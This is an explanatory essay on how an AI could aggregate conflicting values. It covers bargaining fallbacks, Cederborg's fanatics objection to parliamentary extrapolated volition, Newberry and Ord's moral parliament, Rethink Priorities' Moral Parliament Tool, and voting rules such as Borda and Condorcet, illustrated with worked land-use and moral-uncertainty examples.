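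Another approach is to limit the damage that failed bargaining does. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* is about negotiations between separate AI systems, which might make incompatible demands and start a war. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as under the original bargaining, whatever its outcome would have been. For instance, they might agree to replace a destructive conflict with a harmless substitute. This could matter a great deal between real systems, but it helps less when a single AI simulates a bargain. No war would follow in that case anyway, and the harm comes from what the simulated parties concede to avoid an imaginary one.

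The designer of a simulated negotiation can prevent tactical threats more simply by fixing the fallback in advance. The random dictator is such a fallback if each party's true favourite outcome is known, though some people's favourite is one in which others suffer.

### When harm is the aim

Nash's formula usually limits fanaticism, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that an unfavourable fallback can remove that protection. Suppose a theory with 99% credence scores two options at 1 and 0, while a theory with 1% credence scores them at 0 and 1. If the fallback is 0 for both theories, the formula gives the first theory's preferred option a 99% chance of being chosen. If the fallback is −200 for the first theory and 0 for the second, the formula selects the second theory's preferred option for certain. Disagreement scores so badly on the first theory that its bargaining position is very weak,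 despite its 99% credence.

In 2023 Thomas Cederborg described how this could happen in the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition, where every living person has a delegate who represents that person's extrapolated wishes. The delegates negotiate as though a random draw from their votes will decide the outcome, although it won't. Their fallback if they don't agree is therefore the random dictator.

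Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that heretics deserve to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates could vote for the maximum punishment a superintelligence can devise, and everyone else's delegates would have to treat that as a real risk. The fanatics' delegates would prefer a near-certain lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum, and if the maximum is bad enough, the other delegates would too. The delegates would then agree to punish the heretics, even though nearly everyone they represent opposes it.

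A small invented case shows how the size of the concession depends on the numbers. In a population of 100, one person is a fanatic:

| Outcome | Each of the 99 | The fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment | −1 | 50 |
| Maximum punishment | −M | 100 |

The random dictator has a 99% chance of peace and a 1% chance of maximum punishment. It is worth −M/100 to each of the 99 and 1 to the fanatic. The 99 would rather accept the lesser punishment for certain than face the draw if M is more than 100. They would prefer to concede less, and a 2% chance of the lesser punishment is enough to match what the fanatic gets from the draw. Nash's weighted formula selects a point between these limits:

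| Maximum punishment for each of the 99 | Value of the draw to each of them | Chance of lesser punishment |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −1 | 3% |
| −1,000 | −10 | 12% |
| −5,000 | −50 | 52% |
| −10,000 | −100 | 100% |

The other fallbacks give quite different results. If peace is the fallback, the bargain is peace, since any punishment would make the 99 worse off. If the fallback is each party's worst outcome, the 99 start from a certain payoff of −M, and the bargain is the lesser punishment with certainty once M reaches 100. Considering only Pareto efficient options doesn't change this, because the maximum punishment is the fanatic's favourite and is therefore Pareto efficient.

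Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. The page had presented the parliamentary model as a way for a small group that cared strongly about animals to protect them without seizing control of the AI. In the note, Yudkowsky uses *spoilants* to mean people who sincerely want to reverse other people's wishes, or whose own wishes happen to have that effect. Spoilants gain their advantage when most people's utilities have *negative skew*, meaning that the same resources can do much more harm than good.

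In Yudkowsky's illustration, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Choosing a dictator at random is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to an ordinary person, slightly less than getting nothing. So the 1% could demand all resources for their purposes in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky calls this a "more-than-sufficient reason" to reject the random dictator as a starting point.

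His figures show the most that the 1% could demand, and some bargaining rules would give them less. With a similar skew, under Nash's weighted formula, the 99 concede only a 3% chance of the lesser punishment in the invented case, because they have most of the weight. But the parliamentary proposal doesn't require the delegates to use that formula, and a superintelligence might well be able to devise something 10,000 times worse than the lesser punishment.

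The same problem can occur when each party controls its own resources. On Yudkowsky's figures, spending 99% of resources on good things and 1% on harm also has a total value of −0.01. Without a rule against harming others, controlling 1% of the resources gives the fanatics as much leverage as a 1% chance of winning the draw.

In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, Cederborg and Chi argue that the advantage is harmless when the parliament is used as the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed, to handle one person's uncertainty between moral theories. People rarely give credence to theories that demand the maximum harm to other theories, but among billions of people some will want to hurt others. The contrast is real, but they probably overstate it. Anti-natalism isn't hostile to total utilitarianism, yet an anti-natalist's ideal outcome, a world where nobody has any more children,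 is close to a total utilitarian's worst. Under a random dictator, even 1% credence in anti-natalism would give its representative a good deal of leverage.

### Can a better design remove the leverage?

One critic replied that the argument depends on unbounded utilities. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, the lesser and maximum punishments may be almost equally bad, in which case nobody would accept the lesser one for certain to avoid a small chance of the maximum. In the invented case, capping the maximum punishment at −50 makes the draw worth −0.5 to the 99, so they would refuse a certain lesser punishment worth −1. Nash's formula would still give that punishment a 2.5% chance, but the fanatic needs a chance almost that high just to do as well as in the draw.

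But a cap of −10,000 would also bound utility without changing anything in the table. The cap has to be low compared with the harms that the fanatics would settle for, and they can always settle for a milder harm. Cederborg adds that a 1% chance is too large to reasonably ignore. He also expects a superintelligence to find punishments far worse than anything its victims could understand. If people's preferences are that lopsided, a low cap misrepresents them, so it would need to be defended as a limit on bargaining power rather than as a description of what they want.

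Other critics expect extrapolation to remove such wishes, as it removes Fred's wish to kill Steve in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. Removing most of them would help a great deal, because the concession falls faster than the number of fanatics. With one fanatic per 1,000 people and a maximum punishment of −10,000, the chance of the lesser punishment drops from 100% to about 1.2%. The maximum punishment would have to be about a hundred times worse to make the lesser one certain again.

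But extrapolation could also create fanatics. Cederborg describes two animal-rights activists who seem alike in conversation. Todd wants to prevent suffering, while Jeff wants people to have the right morality and is patient with meat-eaters only because he thinks they are misinformed. Jeff would want them punished if he learned that many would still eat meat after hearing all the facts. He would learn this under a procedure that gives everyone full information, and a single Jeff could then have more influence on the bargain than a large number of Todds. Nobody knows how common people like Jeff are, so relying on extrapolation alone would be reckless.

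Designers could also exclude fanatics or change the fallback. Excluding fanatics requires someone to decide who counts as one, and it could make the AI's target harder for everyone else to accept. Cederborg points out that if designers simply dropped the imaginary draw, a narrow but solid majority could do whatever it wanted to everyone else, a risk the draw was supposed to reduce.

Cederborg suggests restricting which preferences count. The AI would consider a preference about someone only if it expressed concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of the AI considering it. In the invented case, this would exclude the fanatic's wish for punishment, so nobody would have a reason to vote for punishment and the bargain would be peace. Cederborg makes the same criticism of every AI target that a large group determines, which raises the question of whether an AI should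 settle such conflicts at all.

It is hard to tell when a preference is about someone. Cederborg's fanatics needn't have any particular heretic in mind, since they believe any world where heresy goes unpunished is bad. They could describe this as a preference about justice. If the rule is based on a preference's effects instead of its description, it covers the fanatics. But it also covers group B, whose town would take away A's wilderness, and group A, whose wilderness would leave B with nowhere to build, so each group could block the other.

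A workable rule would therefore probably have to list the interests that no fallback may violate, such as freedom from torture. Any such list is a value judgement by the designers, but far more people would accept a ban on torture than would agree on whether A's weight should be 45% or 44%. People would find it much harder to agree on whether the list should include a right to wilderness or a right to a home, and that choice alone could decide what happens to the land.

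## How does a moral parliament reach a decision?

Bostrom (2009) sketched the moral parliament in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory is represented by delegates in proportion to the probability the person assigns it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and vote, and the person does whatever they decide.

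In Bostrom's example, someone assigns 10% probability to total utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. She might donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live completely selfishly. The utilitarian delegates get their way on the issue they care about most by conceding the rest.

Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, called the parliament a metaphor that they didn't think was exactly correct. In a comment reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 forum discussion, he added that the delegates shouldn't blackmail one another, but said he hadn't fully specified this ban and had no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord wrote the first formal account in 2021.

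### A parliament of possible selves

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by the forum user crazy88 and a co-author, adapted the moral parliament to a single person. Yudkowsky's proposal may require working out what each individual would want after extrapolation. Philosophers had already found problems with a similar view, that what is good for someone is whatever a fully informed and rational version of her would advise.

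David Sobel raised four objections in 1994. The first is that a person's ideal self at one age may give different advice from her ideal self at another. The next two concern how an ideal self could learn what different lives are like. She might have to live them one after another, with her memory wiped each time. When all the memories came back, she might be unable to judge the lives as she had experienced them, or she might go mad. The fourth is that an advisor used to near-perfection might decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

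In the parliamentary version, an AI simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote and trade. This lets the conflicting advisors reach a decision, and nobody has to live several lives and forget them. The model therefore avoids the first three objections, though probably not the fourth.

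A parliament of a person's possible selves has its own difficulties. No delegate has experienced all the lives under discussion, and accurate simulations of these selves might themselves deserve moral concern. The result also depends heavily on which selves become delegates. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, appointing delegates at random could produce a "vote by the mad". When delegates represent moral theories, a person's credence in each theory determines how many delegates it gets, but a designer has no comparable basis for deciding which possible selves to appoint, or how many of each.

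### Newberry and Ord's procedure

Newberry and Ord treat the moral parliament as a family of methods. The version they tentatively prefer uses *proportional chances voting*, which works as follows:

1. Each theory receives delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. In the simplest case, one percentage point buys one delegate, for a parliament of 100.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
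3. Each delegate votes for one option in each motion.
4. A lottery picks the winner, and each option's chance equals its share of the votes.

Without the second step, this would amount to choosing a dictator at random. Newberry and Ord prefer the lottery to *plurality voting*, in which the option with the most votes wins, because a party with more than half the delegates could ignore everyone else under plurality voting. Under the lottery, every vote changes an option's chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to offer a small minority something in return for its votes.

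The lottery could also select an option that almost everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord therefore add a rule, already in Bostrom's sketch, that the option with the most votes wins, even though the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but this parliament is imaginary, so its designer can stipulate that the delegates don't know.

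The amendment is meant to keep the incentive to compromise while removing the luck, and it can succeed when the compromise is good enough. Suppose 80 delegates favour one option and 20 favour another, and each side scores its own favourite at 100, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 70. If all 20 minority delegates support the compromise, the majority's expected score rises by 14, which is 20% of 70. Each majority delegate who joins them lowers it by 0.3, so up to 46 can join without leaving their side worse off. The compromise could then win by 66 votes to 34.

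If both sides score the compromise at 55, however, the majority gains only 11 from the minority's votes and loses 0.45 for each of its own delegates who joins, so at most 24 will join. The compromise then gets no more than 44 votes, and the majority's favourite wins. The minority gets nothing, having given up its own option for what it believed was a 44% chance of the compromise. The amendment can therefore undo a bargain that the imagined lottery made worthwhile.

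### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral views, which gives her this parliament:

| Moral view | Delegates | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Pie |
| Vertebrate welfare counts too, but clams don't | 30 | Linguine |
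| The welfare of all animals counts | 10 | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

If Kira followed the view she finds most likely, she would order the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think a weighted sum would plausibly select the curry, because the stakes look much higher on the views that condemn the other dishes.

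Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose curry as well. Three of the four groups would firmly oppose the pie, and the 10 delegates who speak for all animals would firmly oppose the linguine. Nobody would strongly object to the curry, although few would put it first. Newberry and Ord say the case doesn't contain enough detail for a formal verdict, so they offer curry only as the most plausible result.

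The conclusion relies on judgement in at least two places. The 20 delegates who oppose pork have no reason to prefer linguine to curry or the reverse. If they all voted for linguine, it would start with 50 votes. If they all voted for curry, pie would have 40 votes and the other dishes 30 each.

It is harder to see how bargaining would elect the curry. Even with all 20 of those votes, curry trails the pie by 10, so it needs votes from delegates who prefer another dish. The 40 human-welfare delegates rank curry last, so they have no reason to help it win. The 30 vertebrate-welfare delegates would give up linguine only in return for fewer votes for the pie, and the human-welfare delegates control those votes. If dinner is the only motion, no deal that benefits everyone who makes it will elect the curry, however strong or weak the preferences are.

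Curry becomes a sensible prediction once the parliament has other issues to vote on. The human-welfare delegates care little about one meal, so they could concede it in exchange for votes on something more important to them. Newberry and Ord allow such trades, but the result then depends on decisions outside the example.

### The parliament decides about the land

In the three-group example, A has 45 delegates, B has 35 and C has 20. If the groups make no deals, each votes for its favourite, and the lottery gives Wild a 45% chance, Dense 35% and Sparse 20%.

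No deal could benefit all three groups, because every lottery over these uses is Pareto efficient. Two groups also couldn't both gain by making the third worse off. Even A and B, who look like the most promising pair because they want opposite things and hold 80 votes between them, would both lose by compromising on Sparse. If one delegate from each switches to Sparse, A's expected score falls by 0.8 and B's by 0.6. Such an exchange can benefit both groups only if their scores for the compromise add up to more than 100, and A gives Sparse 10 and B gives it 20. The other pairs have nothing to trade, because B and C disagree about whether a vote should go to Dense or Sparse, and A and C disagree about whether it should go to Wild or Sparse.

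*Metanormative Methods*, a guide to decision rules from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, suggests a similar rule of thumb of not expecting a compromise on a project unless every side considers it at least half as promising as its own favourite. By that standard, a parliament will often have no deals to make.

Under the amendment, Wild wins with 45 votes, and both B and C get their worst outcome. C's delegates vote for Sparse because they wrongly think this gives it a 20% chance, when it has none. If they knew the real rule, they could vote for Dense, which would win by 55 to 45 and give C a score of 45 instead of 0. A designer can hide the rule from imaginary delegates, but real people in group C could read how the system works and ask for delegates who vote accordingly.

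The amendment also puts delegates at a disadvantage if they split their votes between similar options. Newberry and Ord count it as an advantage that ten varieties of utilitarianism that agree about a choice have the same influence as one theory with the same total credence, but this is true only if they agree completely. Suppose all of A's delegates want wild land, but 23 would put a footpath on the north side and 22 on the south. Under a lottery, dividing their votes hardly hurts them, so they have no reason to unite. But when the parliament counts the votes, Dense wins with 35.

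### Does it avoid comparisons and fanaticism?

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament needs no common scale, because a theory's power comes only from its number of delegates. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls the underlying principle *Proportional Say*, which means that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it uses. The claim holds for the procedure itself, since multiplying all of C's scores by ten would not change any delegate's vote or any deal a delegate would accept.

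However, the parliament can overlook how much is at stake. A contributor to the *Polymath-style attack* discussion imagined a parliament with a single decision to make. On one theory, option A is vastly worse than option B, while on a slightly more probable theory, A is a tiny bit better. Because the delegates have no other votes to trade, the amended parliament picks A. The contributor thought this was a bad outcome and that designers couldn't dismiss the case as unrealistic, since someone might face one important decision on her deathbed.

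The contributor preferred to let strength of feeling count directly, which risks bringing back the need for a common scale. Others suggested having the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will arise, or adding dummy bills to give them something to trade. Dummy bills might help the first theory, but what it could get in exchange for its votes would then depend on which bills the designer invented.

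Greaves finds a similar limit when she models the parliament's negotiation with Nash's formula, a choice she justifies partly by noting that several sensible-looking bargaining procedures lead to Nash's solution. Her version responds to stakes when the parliament negotiates many issues together, but only by comparing how much different issues matter to the same theory. This seems to be the most any method could offer without a common scale. It works well for a theory that cares about a few issues, but does nothing for one whose supporters have more at stake than everyone else on every issue.

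That same feature protects against fanaticism. The newcomer that decided the weighted sum with 0.1% of the weight would have one delegate in a parliament of 1,000. That delegate's vote would add 0.1 percentage points to Sparse's chance in a lottery, and under the amendment it would matter only if the count were almost tied. The protection is incomplete, since a small party can still gain leverage if its favourite option is terrible enough for everyone else, as Cederborg's fanatics do.

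Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament captures intuitions about compromise better than a weighted sum, because some parliaments could choose a middle option that no weighted sum would select. Their preferred version is unlikely to choose such an option. A compromise that each side scores at 45, for example, fails the test that ruled out a deal between A and B, because the two scores add up to less than 100. The procedure does add a motive to look for compromises that beat the lottery, including ones that nobody had proposed before the talks began.

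They concede that when the parliament votes on two options at a time, its choices can form a cycle, as they can under narrow normalization. They call this a major theoretical defect, but one that is almost necessary to avoid fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's 2013 argument that any approach to uncertainty must be reckless about small chances of enormous stakes, problematically timid, or inconsistent in this way. A designer who chooses a parliament because it resists fanaticism is therefore probably accepting some inconsistency.

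### Who sets the agenda?

The parliament also faces a dilemma about how many decisions to take at one sitting. Taking them one at a time rules out trades between decisions and can leave every theory worse off, as with Jenny's separate coin tosses. But if the parliament took a lifetime's decisions in a single sitting, nobody could work out the result.

Newberry and Ord settle for common sense in deciding when to convene the parliament and how to set its motions. They would convene it when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options are fairly well defined. This is reasonable advice for an individual, but an AI's designer would have to turn it into explicit rules, and those rules would affect the results.

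In the land example, removing a losing option from the agenda can change the winner under the amendment. With all three uses on the list, Wild wins. If someone removes Sparse, C's delegates switch to Dense, which wins by 55 to 45. C prefers this result to Wild, so it does better when its own favourite isn't on the list. If someone removes Dense instead, B's delegates switch to Sparse, which wins by the same margin. The plain lottery is less sensitive to the agenda, since removing Sparse only raises the chance of Dense from 35% to 55%.

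Decision theorists can borrow a widely accepted theory of choice under factual uncertainty, but there is no accepted design for a moral parliament. Newberry and Ord admit that specifying one completely may be roughly as hard as "solving the problem of ideal governance", though they regard this as a challenge rather than a decisive objection. That is reasonable for an early philosophical proposal, but the missing rules about agendas, threats and the scope of deals are a large part of the procedure that someone building a system would need.

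One benefit of this looseness is that a parliament can serve as a framework for comparing other methods. Following the most probable theory amounts to giving the largest party absolute power. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible is like letting delegates approve as many options as they wish, without making deals. Using a weighted sum is like having delegates score every option and adding up the scores.

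### A parliament in software

Rethink Priorities built a Moral Parliament Tool, released in 2024, that lets users compare such rules on the same inputs. It deals with charitable giving, and the user supplies three things:

- *Worldviews.* Each one has settings for which creatures matter, whether future individuals count, how much weight to put on preventing harm as opposed to creating benefits, what makes outcomes valuable (such as pleasure or justice), and how much risk is acceptable.
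- *Projects.* The tool includes 19 hypothetical ones. The user can adjust who benefits from each, how large the benefits would be, and how likely the project is to fail or backfire.
- *Delegates.* The user gives each worldview a number of delegates that matches her credence in it, or its share of support in a group.

The tool combines the first two inputs into a score for each project under each worldview, then divides the money using the rule the user selects. The available rules include a weighted sum, several voting rules, Nash bargaining, and a version of the moral marketplace without contracts between worldviews. Newberry and Ord's proportional chances voting is not available.

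In one test, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with limited resources. Using a 2019 survey of its members as a rough guide, Rethink Priorities assigned two thirds of the delegates to forms of utilitarianism and the rest to views further from utilitarianism. The delegates considered nine projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare, and the prevention of global catastrophes.

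| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| Most probable worldview decides | Mainly preventing catastrophes |
| Weighted sum | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Several areas, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace | Widely spread |
| Nash bargaining | Widely spread |

The worldviews, projects and delegate numbers were the same in every row. Some of the contrast comes from how the tool applies the rules. In ranked choice voting, delegates rank single projects, and the tool repeatedly eliminates the one with the fewest first-place votes until one project wins all the money. In approval voting, delegates approve any division of the whole budget that gives them at least 80% of the value of their ideal division. The tool also assumes by default that extra money does less and less good, which encourages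 spreading it, but Rethink Priorities reports the same general patterns without that assumption.

Nash bargaining and the marketplace give similar results because the delegates seldom find a deal that improves on the fallback, in which each worldview spends its own share. *Metanormative Methods* lists kinds of deal that could be more common in a fuller model. For example, delegates who expect rapid progress in AI might take more money now in return for less later if that progress doesn't happen. The tool can't represent bargains that extend over time, so it may understate how much negotiation would change the results.

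The result also depends on factual assumptions, and some rules are more sensitive to them than others. One of the projects is the Cassandra Fund, which campaigns for safety laws by raising public awareness of existential threats. With equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it does poorly under the weighted sum, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities assumed the fund's potential benefits were ten times as large, the weighted sum and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still didn't.

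These results are weak evidence about where anyone should give money, because the projects are invented and the settings are debatable. The developers discussed the settings for many hours and found it hard to agree. They also warn that the scores may misrepresent worldviews that are mainly about what is permissible, whose delegates might behave differently in a parliament. The comparison between rules is more informative, because each rule received the same inputs. A group that agreed on every fact about the projects and on every delegate's views would still have to choose between giving everything to shrimp and dividing the money across all three areas.

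## What can voting rules settle when only rankings are known?

Rethink Priorities' tool needs a score for every project under every worldview, and its developers found the settings behind those scores hard to agree on. Most voting rules need only the order in which each party ranks the options. Rankings are easier to learn, because an AI can build them up by asking people which of two options they prefer. To learn that group C scores dense settlement at 45, it would have to ask what chance of sparse settlement C would accept in exchange, and few people answer such questions consistently. A small error in a score can also change the result. If C's true score is 51, C's ranking is the same but the weighted sum switches from Wild to Dense.

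Some moral theories may have no intensities to measure. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is plausibly one of them. In it, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they see no sense in asking which gap is larger. Lotteries can't be used to compare the gaps, because under the theory any gamble with a chance of murder may be worse than a lie, however small the chance.

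### Six rules and the land

Group A ranks the uses Wild, Sparse, Dense. Group B ranks them Dense, Sparse, Wild, and group C ranks them Sparse, Dense, Wild. The weights are still 45%, 35% and 20%.

*Plurality voting* selects Wild, which has 45% of the first choices, although the other 55% of the population rank it last.

*Instant runoff* is the ranked choice voting in Rethink Priorities' tool. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and moves that option's votes to those voters' next choices. Here Sparse is eliminated first, C's votes move to Dense, and Dense wins by 55 to 45. Under this rule, extra support can make an option lose. Suppose 39% of voters rank three options x, y, z, another 35% rank them y, z, x, and 26% rank them z, x, y. Option z is eliminated and x wins. But if 10% of all voters, all from the second group, move x to the top of their rankings, y is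 eliminated instead, and z beats x by 51 to 49. MacAskill and colleagues set instant runoff aside for this reason.

The *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda introduced in 1784, gives an option one point for each option a party ranks below it, multiplied by the party's weight. Wild gets 2 × 0.45 = 0.90. Dense gets 2 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.90. Sparse gets 0.45 + 0.35 + 2 × 0.20 = 1.20 and wins.

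*Condorcet methods* compare the options two at a time and select the Condorcet winner if there is one. Here the winner is Sparse, which beats Wild by 55 to 45 and Dense by 65 to 35.

There isn't always a Condorcet winner, and the methods differ in how they choose when there isn't one. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, a manager is choosing among a single mother, a well-qualified graduate and a young man from a poor background. The manager gives 30% credence to a view that ranks them in that order, 30% to one that ranks them graduate, young man, mother, and 40% to one that ranks them young man, mother, graduate. The mother beats the graduate 70 to 30, the graduate beats the young man 60 to 40, and the young man beats the mother 70 to 30. The *Simpson–Kramer method* selects the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which is the young man.

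A *maximal lottery* draws the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no option would beat the lottery on average. An option beats the lottery on average if its majority margins over the possible winners, each weighted by that winner's probability, add up to more than zero. In the hiring case, the probabilities are 20% for the mother and 40% for each of the others. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always selects it, so in the land case it selects Sparse.

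*Approval voting* uses lists instead of rankings. Each party approves as many options as it likes, and the option with the most approval wins. The rankings don't determine where each party draws the line, and for the land that decides everything:

| Lowest score a group approves | Wild | Sparse | Dense | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 20% | 35% | Wild |
| 40 | 45% | 20% | 55% | Dense |
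| 10 | 45% | 100% | 55% | Sparse |

### First in the rankings, last in the sum

Sparse settlement beats both other uses head to head, but its weighted sum of 31.5 is the lowest of the three. The majorities behind it include groups that only slightly prefer it. For example, moving from Dense to Sparse raises A's score by only 10 and lowers B's by 80, but the rule just counts A as in favour.

The Borda count gives the same result as a weighted sum in which every party scores its favourite at 100, its second choice at 50 and its last at 0. With those scores, Sparse totals 60 and each of the other options totals 45. Group A actually scores Sparse at 10, and Group B scores it at 20. With all other scores unchanged, Sparse would win the weighted sum if the population-weighted average of these two scores were above about 31.

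So if the scores are accurate, the voting rules go wrong here because rankings can't show that A and B would both prefer a coin toss between Wild and Dense. Someone who knew only the rankings could still reasonably have guessed that a second choice lay about halfway up the scale.

The scores may not be accurate, though. If A's true score for Sparse were 60, Sparse would win the weighted sum with 54, so A would have good reason to report 10 instead. A designer who suspected this might well trust the rankings more. Sparse can also be defended without using intensities, because most people prefer it to each of the other uses. That gives people a reason to accept the choice of Sparse, but it doesn't show that Sparse serves them best.

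### Moral theories as voters

For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count, weighted by a person's credence in each theory. They start with a judge, Julia, who is almost sure that a defendant is innocent. She can convict him, acquit him, or order a retrial. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. A retrial would make a riot much less likely. From best to worst, Julia gives 35% credence to a theory that ranks the options convict, retrial, acquit; 34% to one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict; and 31% to one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict.

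If Julia follows the theory she finds most likely, or picks the option most likely to be right, she convicts. But she is certain that a retrial is at least second best, and only slightly less confident that it is best than that conviction is best. The Borda count selects the retrial.

Condorcet methods also pick a retrial, since it beats both alternatives head to head. Julia's case therefore counts only against rules that ignore everything below first place. MacAskill and colleagues instead reject Condorcet methods for violating *updating consistency*, the requirement that becoming more confident in a theory shouldn't make the result worse according to that theory.

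In their example, Jane, a military commander, must take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a diversion, bomb a munitions factory, go in as she is, or arm her soldiers much more heavily. The strictest of her five moral theories ranks going in as she is first, then heavier arms, then the factory, then the hospital. When she gives that theory a sixteenth of her credence, the Simpson–Kramer method selects heavier arms. If new arguments for the theory raise her credence in it to a quarter, the method switches to bombing the factory, which that theory ranks below heavier arms.

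This happens because the strict theory's extra weight also counts against its second choice, heavier arms, which now loses to "going in as she is" by 40 percentage points instead of 25. Meanwhile, the factory's worst defeat shrinks from 37.5 points to 10. Under the Borda count, the same change in credence moves the choice from the hospital to heavier arms, which the strict theory ranks higher. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method can violate this condition when there are at least four options.

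*Scoring rules*, which give fixed points for each place in a ranking, never violate it. MacAskill and colleagues single out the Borda count among them by adding a condition called *cancellation*, which says that all the options should tie if, for every pair, the person thinks either is equally likely to be better. Suppose groups A and B each had half the weight and C had none. Every pair of uses would then divide the population equally, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. One could object that Sparse is the safe choice, since nobody ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that someone who is neutral about risk when adding up choiceworthiness should also be neutral when adding up ranks.

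MacAskill and colleagues aren't certain that Borda's approach is better in general. They compare a tennis player who narrowly wins every match with one who narrowly loses to her but easily beats everyone else. Condorcet methods pick the first player and the Borda count picks the second, and they can see arguments for both.

### Does the Borda count invent intensities?

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that the Borda count, which gives equal points for each step in a ranking, is arbitrary unless the rankings conceal cardinal values. In an election they often do, and it is reasonable to guess that a voter's first and second choices are about as far apart as her second and third. But a theory may hold that options can only be ranked. Equal points then represent the theory as having intensities that it doesn't have.

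The land example supports his objection. If a second place earned 0.6 points instead of 1, Wild would beat Sparse by 0.90 to 0.88. Updating consistency allows either number, so the argument for exactly 1 depends on cancellation. But the defence of cancellation relies on a neutrality about risk taken from theories that do have intensities. MacAskill and colleagues could reply that Borda scores only distribute influence and don't measure how strongly a theory favours an option. That answers the charge of misrepresenting theories, but doesn't explain why influence should fall in equal steps.

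In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) sees a similar difficulty among voting theorists. One school infers how strongly voters prefer an option from where they rank it, which he thinks is seriously unreliable. The other relies on pairwise majorities, which are more reliable but may discard too much information.

Tarsney also objects that theories come in many more forms than the Borda count was designed for. One example in *Vive la Différence?* is an extreme libertarianism that consists only of prohibitions, so that every action is simply permissible or impermissible. Under the Borda count, that theory's influence depends heavily on how the rule scores ties. Approval voting suits it much better, because the theory already determines which actions to approve. Other theories include infinite values, or several kinds of value with no exchange rate between them.

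Theories that only rank options are also hard to combine with theories that measure them. A natural method first adds up the theories that share a scale, then lets the combined result vote alongside the rest. MacAskill and colleagues show that, under this method, an option can win because a person stops believing a theory that favours it. Suppose she has 4/9 credence in a theory that only ranks three options, with x first, y second and z third. She has 2/9 in a second theory that scores them 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a third that scores them 0, 10 and 20 on the same scale. The two scored theories together favour z, and with 5/9 of the credence they outvote the first theory. If she loses all confidence in the second theory, which favours x, the first theory has 4/7 of the remaining credence and x wins.

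They therefore tentatively prefer a single-step method, which scales Borda scores to have the same variance as the other theories' scores and then adds all the scores together. Tarsney tentatively defends the staged method as the least bad of the approaches he considers. The single-step method seems better for an AI that must keep updating its weights, but it relies on the equal steps that he objects to.

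Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a problem for the Borda count and several other rules that avoid comparing theories. Over a series of choices, these rules can give a worse result on every theory than the opposite choices would have. Suppose a person is equally confident in three theories and decides on three proposals one at a time. Each proposal is worth +1 on two theories and −3 on the third, and the −3 falls on a different theory each time. Every proposal passes with two thirds of the credence, so the total on each theory is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, whereas rejecting all three would have given 0. As with Jenny's coin tosses, deciding the proposals together would avoid the loss.

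### Adding a near-copy

Suppose somebody proposes a second dense town, identical to the first except for slightly worse drains. Every group ranks it directly below the original, so nobody has any reason to choose it. Adding it still changes the result of the Borda count, as does adding a slightly worse version of the wilderness.

| Near-copy on the list | Wild | Sparse | Dense | Borda's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
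| None | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.90 | Sparse |
| A slightly worse dense town | 1.35 | 1.85 | 1.90 | Dense |
| A slightly worse wilderness | 1.90 | 1.75 | 1.45 | Wild |
| Both | 2.35 | 2.40 | 2.45 | Dense |

The copy gives Dense an extra point from everyone, because everyone ranks Dense above the copy. Sparse gets an extra point only from A and C, since B prefers even the copy to Sparse. Removing Pareto-dominated options would eliminate this copy but might not eliminate others. Suppose the list instead includes three variants of Dense that C likes slightly better than the original and that A and B like slightly less. These variants needn't be dominated, and Dense would still beat Sparse, by 3.30 to 3.15.

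MacAskill and colleagues discuss a related case, due to Graham Oddie, in which the copies tie. A bystander can do nothing while a runaway train kills five people, divert it towards one person, or push a large man in front of it. Given her credences, the Borda count ranks diverting the train first. If she can divert it by flipping a switch either left or right, and these are counted as two options, the Borda count ranks doing nothing first.

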